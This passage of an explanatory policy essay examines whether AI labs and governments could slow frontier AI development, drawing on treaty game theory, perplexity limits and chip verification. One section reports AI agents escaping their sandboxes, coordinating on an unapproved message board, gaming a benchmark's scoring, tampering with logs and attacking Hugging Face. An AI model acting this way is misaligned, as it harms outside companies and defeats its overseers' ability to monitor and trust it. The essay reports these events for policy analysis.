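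Few companies made CFCs, which made the agreement easier to reach and to police. DuPont, the largest, had about a quarter of the world market and expected to sell the replacements. Members couldn't trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so refusing to join meant losing customers. A trade ban like this mainly hurts the countries that stay outside, whereas the only punishment in the slowdown game is for everyone to start racing again, which also hurts the countries that kept their word.

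People did cheat. Smugglers brought large amounts of CFCs into the United States in the 1990s. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, began to rise again after 2012, but scientists monitoring the atmosphere did not report the increase until 2018. Other researchers traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

Why did the agreement survive a cheat that lasted about five years? Replace the numbers in the slowdown game with letters, so that cheating brings T, cooperation brings R and racing together brings P. The condition becomes

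δ^L ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

In a slow-moving industry, δ might be 0.98 a month. With the original scores of 4, 3 and 1, someone must detect cheating within about 54 months, so five years would be too slow. But a country with a good substitute for CFCs gains little by cheating. If that lowers T from 4 to 3.1, the limit rises to about 150 months. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a cheap substitute can make up for slow detection. (The first substitutes caused a problem of their own. Many are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to cut back on those as well.)

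### What keeps a slowdown going

Secret cheating, the main worry in the models, didn't end any of the four agreements. Japan and the Soviet Union both broke off openly because they had come to expect more from racing, so better inspectors could not have prevented it. The repeated game leaves out this kind of exit because its scores never change, while real governments change their leaders, their fears and their estimates of who would win. An agreement probably won't last long if it is worth keeping only under the conditions that held when it was signed.

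The Montreal Protocol adapts to change better than the other agreements did. Two-thirds of its members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds everyone, so no single government can veto an update. The naval powers could revise their limits only by negotiating a new treaty.

In AI, conditions can change even while both sides comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower makes most of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer, so it would need twelve months to catch up if it started cheating on the first day of the pause. The visible gap between the countries' models stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep adding chips, so a program that starts later runs faster. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up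 if it started cheating after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

The amount of monitoring required is inversely proportional to this catch-up time, so it roughly doubles over the two years. Eventually monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to either country, which happens after about 19 months in Gan's example. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last about 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the countries never agree to one. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the limit falls to about 11 months. The costs and payoffs are invented, so these figures aren't forecasts. Still, a long pause would need either a limit on new chips or monitoring that improves every year.

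The countries can also make cooperation more valuable. If both commit to the same amount of safety research during the pause, Gan's limit rises from 19 months to about 25.

In this model, a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause, because a country that gets caught loses so much. But a government that cheats anyway will succeed about two times in three. Rivals might tolerate those odds for an extra cruiser, but not for a system that could give one side a permanent advantage.

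Negotiators should consider how much a country would gain by cheating as well as how likely it is to be caught. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible AI agreements by how much a country would improve its chance of winning the race if it suddenly broke them. A country that has only promised not to use its chips can start racing the day it leaves the agreement, but if it has to build new data centers first, its rival has time to respond.

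## Could the major economies slow AI development together?

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the top AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case the world ever needs one.

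Amodei says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up AI research and because a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well AI systems can exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and should have had no contact with the others. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that agents had reached the open internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs.

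*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what METR found when it investigated with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the scoring worked than to steal the answers. At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

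The three researchers who carried out the investigation spent only six days in total at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's repost of the report (2026). OpenAI could redact what they published, though they wrote that it had removed little that affected their conclusions.

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the attack. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, a warning quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei's own fear, which is not a finding of the investigation, is that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

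### What the companies propose

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains that pacing doesn't mean an end to training. Companies would keep improving their models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The essay, published in September, sets out three steps:

1. Every frontier company lets a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with much the same access as employees. These embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
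2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and has begun working with them. The other two steps need partners.

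In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a good law would make companies assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI without human involvement, and it would pace the frontier as a whole.

Anthropic has started doing some of this on its own. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. If a new generation takes three months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 15% at most, and by less if researchers use the time for other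 work.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, November 30. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable, but companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

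A speed limit and a capability cap work differently. Suppose AI scores 100 on some scale and gains 20 points a year. A speed limit of 10 points a year lets it reach 150 after five years, whether or not anyone has learned to control it. A cap at 110 changes nothing for six months and then stops progress until the safeguards are ready. The cap is better if nobody knows how long safety research will take, but it works only if the companies agree on where to set it and on what counts as ready.

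OpenAI's statement settles neither. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair for now, because a limit doesn't restrain anyone if it has no number, no one to judge compliance and no penalty, but Pachocki had at least suggested how to measure one.

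### Perplexity as a speedometer

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word. Suppose it gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually came next. Its perplexity is

(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4.

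The model had a perplexity of 4, meaning its average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each of the three words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear when the loss on this sample reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to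 agree not to pass a common limit until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI.

Perplexity has one big advantage over the compute thresholds in current laws, because it also registers improvements that come from better algorithms.

Kaplan mainly objects that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not what the model learns afterward from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives Anthropic's capability scores for four OpenAI models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss.

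| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on perplexity would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, although o3 was more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly three years of progress.

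Kaplan also thinks companies could easily evade a limit by training a model to have a worse loss without being less capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to recent incidents.

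*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could game a perplexity limit. The company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any word with a Z in it, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would catch that trick easily but could miss a subtler one.

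Comparing companies' models is also tricky because each company divides text differently into tokens, the words or parts of words that models read. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that comparing losses per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead would fix most of the problem.

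*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that confidence can also distort perplexity. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The cautious model gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time, so its best guess is always right, and its perplexity is 1.67. The confident model gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions and 10% on the other. It gets that one wrong but still has a better (lower) perplexity of 1.27.

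In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the frontier of open-weight models, which anyone can download (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a perplexity cap would at most halve the pace of AI progress.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, as METR found when it tried to estimate the acceleration at Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues would accept a perplexity limit despite its flaws, as long as a neutral party judged compliance and companies kept improving the standard. Perplexity seems most useful as an alarm, since a sharp fall could trigger closer testing without anyone having to treat perplexity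 as a complete measure of danger.

### What governments have agreed to

In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a "morally binding" agreement that no public authority enforces. Altman says it commits them to developing safety standards and best practices, and Amodei says it also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

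The same month, President Trump hosted a state visit from China, and the White House announced that the two countries would set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline helps if an AI agent attacks a Chinese bank and Beijing needs to know quickly whether Washington ordered it. But it only works if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

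China's official position allows safety rules but not American control of them. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says AI should always remain under human control. It also opposes "forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI and rejects unilateral restrictions on the supply chain, an obvious reference to American chip controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization open to all countries.

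Chinese critics have called pacing a Cold War tactic. Their suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping advanced chips away from it. According to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the plan in his June essay centers on a coalition of the United States and its allies, and its aims include tighter chip controls and democratic leadership of AI. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request to stay in second place, much as Japan came to see its smaller share of battleships.

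Other countries have tried to reach an agreement without waiting for the United States and China. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

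Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. That would be very fast. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, but it didn't exist until July 1957.

The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research group, thinks a coalition of democracies isn't enough for risks that cross every border. It wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next big leap in AI, and it wants an international body that could restrict the most dangerous systems. A UN process would give countries outside the race a voice, but it would still depend on the United States and China letting inspectors in.

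### Could anyone check?

To verify a slowdown, inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are and what they are being used for. Large data centers are hard to hide because their power lines and cooling equipment would probably reveal them. A hundred thousand H100 chips, with their cooling, use about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use.

Inspectors also need to know what happens inside a declared data center. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The owner would later have to show that each snapshot came from a permitted training run, and inspectors could repeat part of the run to confirm it. They wouldn't have to check every chip. If a company secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, the chance that a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them is

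1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

This works only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips and nobody can tamper with the records. Smuggling makes a complete list hard to get. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that shipped, or tried to ship, at least $160 million of advanced Nvidia chips to China and other places.

A hidden site with 10,000 chips would use about 14 megawatts, which a factory could disguise. It would take almost ten months to complete a training run at California's compute threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then a year later the same site could get the same result in just over three months. So inspectors would have to look for smaller sites each year.

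Embedded evaluators could catch things that counting chips would not, such as a new training method or a company that ignores its own safety rules. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that governments place inside large banks. Those supervisors don't always prevent bank failures. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors when it failed in March 2023. Evaluators also need the power to stop a training run, or at least a way to alert someone who has that power.

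They also need the freedom to publish, which METR didn't fully have at Anthropic. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log every incident systematically and open the worst ones to independent investigation. Air crash investigators work in much this way, but they have legal powers, while METR needs the companies' permission. Placing American or neutral evaluators inside a Chinese company, or Chinese ones inside OpenAI, would also be much harder, because each government would suspect them of spying.

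### Progress without new chips, and models without owners

Even perfect chip inspections wouldn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms. Larsen and colleagues warn that a limit on finished models would let unused discoveries pile up. A company that left the agreement could then use them all at once, and someone who stole them could use them sooner.

The best reply is to limit the computing power that goes into research, since new ideas need testing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they use their chips, have independent auditors check the figures, and then move chips away from research that makes models more capable. In one illustration, the share for this research falls from 64% to 19%. In Cotra's simple model, where labor and experimental computing power count equally, that would cut the rate of discovery to

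√(19 ÷ 64) ≈ 54%

of its old level. But if better AI then supplied 3.4 times as much research labor, discovery would be back at its old speed. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in AI progress, by about a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to set up something more lasting.

Open-weight models are a different problem, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. OpenAI has asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and warned that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier. Slowing the leading developers helps a little, since many open developers learn from them, and it gives hospitals and power companies more time to fix their software before someone can use a free model to attack it. But if open developers keep their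 pace, they will gradually close the gap. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a rule that companies must test a model before publishing its weights would need China's support. Chinese regulators already review chatbots before companies can offer them to the public, so they could add such a test without building a new system.

### Competition law, the American lead and investors

Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would be agreeing to delay a danger rather than a safeguard, but a judge might not accept that distinction, and the companies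 could use the same meetings to fix prices.

Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Congress could set the limits itself, so the companies wouldn't have to agree on them. Officials can also approve and supervise an agreement between companies. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used a 1950 law to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic with some protection from antitrust claims.

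Many people in Washington care more about staying ahead of China than about slowing AI development. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and cut their speed in half while Chinese developers keep going. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 16 months. If Chinese developers rely on copying American models, they will slow down too and the lead will last longer. A six-week delay would shorten the lead by at most six weeks. So the United States could probably slow down briefly on its own and stay ahead, but a long slowdown would need Chinese participation or a growing American advantage in chips.

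Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power, largely because of export controls, and that they shouldn't help China catch up. Those controls make a unilateral slowdown safer but a joint one harder to negotiate. One compromise would be to give Chinese companies more computing power in return for inspections. Renting them chips in data centers abroad would be safer than selling them chips, because the data center's owner can cut off a company that breaks the rules.

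Investors may punish a company that slows down, especially one whose share price assumes years of rapid growth. But a slowdown in research can leave more chips for paying customers. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. That could raise revenue for a while, and if every rival slowed too, no company would lose customers to a better model. The risk of investor backlash is greater for a startup that has few customers and has promised investors a breakthrough.

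### Halt, pace or keep going

Some people think pacing doesn't go nearly far enough. They argue that an AI system's goals emerge from training, not from code that developers write and could inspect, and that nobody yet knows how to check those goals reliably. Davidmanheim would start with a complete stop to training until companies agree on rules. A statement published in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

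Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and sick people would wait longer for cures. He also thinks the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense then, since the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But current models are useful for this research, so he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

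A halt does have one practical advantage. If all large training runs are illegal, an inspector who finds one doesn't have to decide whether the company took enough care. But a halt requires each country to give up more, so it is harder to agree on and more tempting to break.

Others think slowing down would do more harm than good. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. The humanitarian version of this argument is the stronger one. Suppose AI would soon save 10 million lives a year. In lives alone, a one-year delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than

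10 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.12 percentage points,

not counting future generations. Someone who thinks the risk is 10%, and that a year of research could remove a tenth of it, would gladly wait. Someone who thinks the delay would mostly help a less careful developer catch up would not. So much of the disagreement is about whether anyone would use the time well.

Some people who might support a slowdown don't want AI companies to lead it, including Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University. A company that designs the limit can choose a measure on which it does well, or safety rules that a smaller rival can't afford. Landymore makes fun of Altman for worrying about the speed of AI while running one of the companies that set it. But governments need the companies' data, and OpenAI gave competitors useful information when it published its losses. The companies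 can supply measurements without setting the limits.

### How far could each group get?

These grades are rough judgments about the next two years.

| Who slows down | What they could plausibly do | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Delay a model by weeks and admit evaluators | High |
| One company | Stay well behind the frontier for a year | Low |
| US companies together | Share safety standards voluntarily | High |
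| US companies together | Obey common limits on models or research | Moderate with a new law, low without one |
| Allied democracies | Coordinate testing and chip controls | Moderate |
| United States and China | Report incidents to each other | Moderate |
| United States and China | Accept binding limits with inspections | Low |

A single company can act immediately, as Anthropic has shown, but it can't do so for long without falling behind. The American companies are few, already talk to each other, and all answer to one government. A federal law could slow most frontier AI development at once, but Congress would have to pass it, and the president asked to sign it might prefer to stay ahead of China.

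Allied democracies have more influence over AI chips than over AI models. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of those chips. These countries could help enforce a slowdown if the United States wanted one, but they couldn't impose one on it. The EU could, however, require testing as a condition of access to its market.

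Agreement between the United States and China is the hardest to reach, but a narrow deal is possible. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Earlier that year, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That is close to the limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei now wants written into law. The two governments could start by giving each other the same kind of incident report, which requires no inspectors and reveals fairly little about who is ahead.

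### What to do with the time

If AI develops at half speed for two years, governments gain one year. That isn't enough time to write a typical important US rule, which takes about four years. If the slowdown lasted all four years, the length of the tasks that models can do would grow 64-fold, instead of 4,096-fold at the faster recent rate.

Governments would get more from a slowdown if they used the time for work that doesn't depend on predicting the next model. They could hire and train evaluators, give an agency the power to stop a dangerous release, and practice using the hotline with China. They could help hospitals, banks and electricity companies find and fix flaws in their software. They could pay for tamper-resistant chip records and test inspections at home before asking another country to accept them. Meanwhile, companies could improve the security of their models, and researchers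 could study why agents like those at OpenAI cheat together.

Someone also has to decide when to speed up again. Pachocki suggests waiting for a concrete advance, such as a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Zach Stein-Perlman, who replied to Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If he is right, a temporary slowdown could become open-ended, and the companies and governments that agreed to a year would have to negotiate again under pressure from investors and from each other. They would do better to agree beforehand on who makes that decision, what evidence it requires, and what happens if they don't have that evidence by the deadline.
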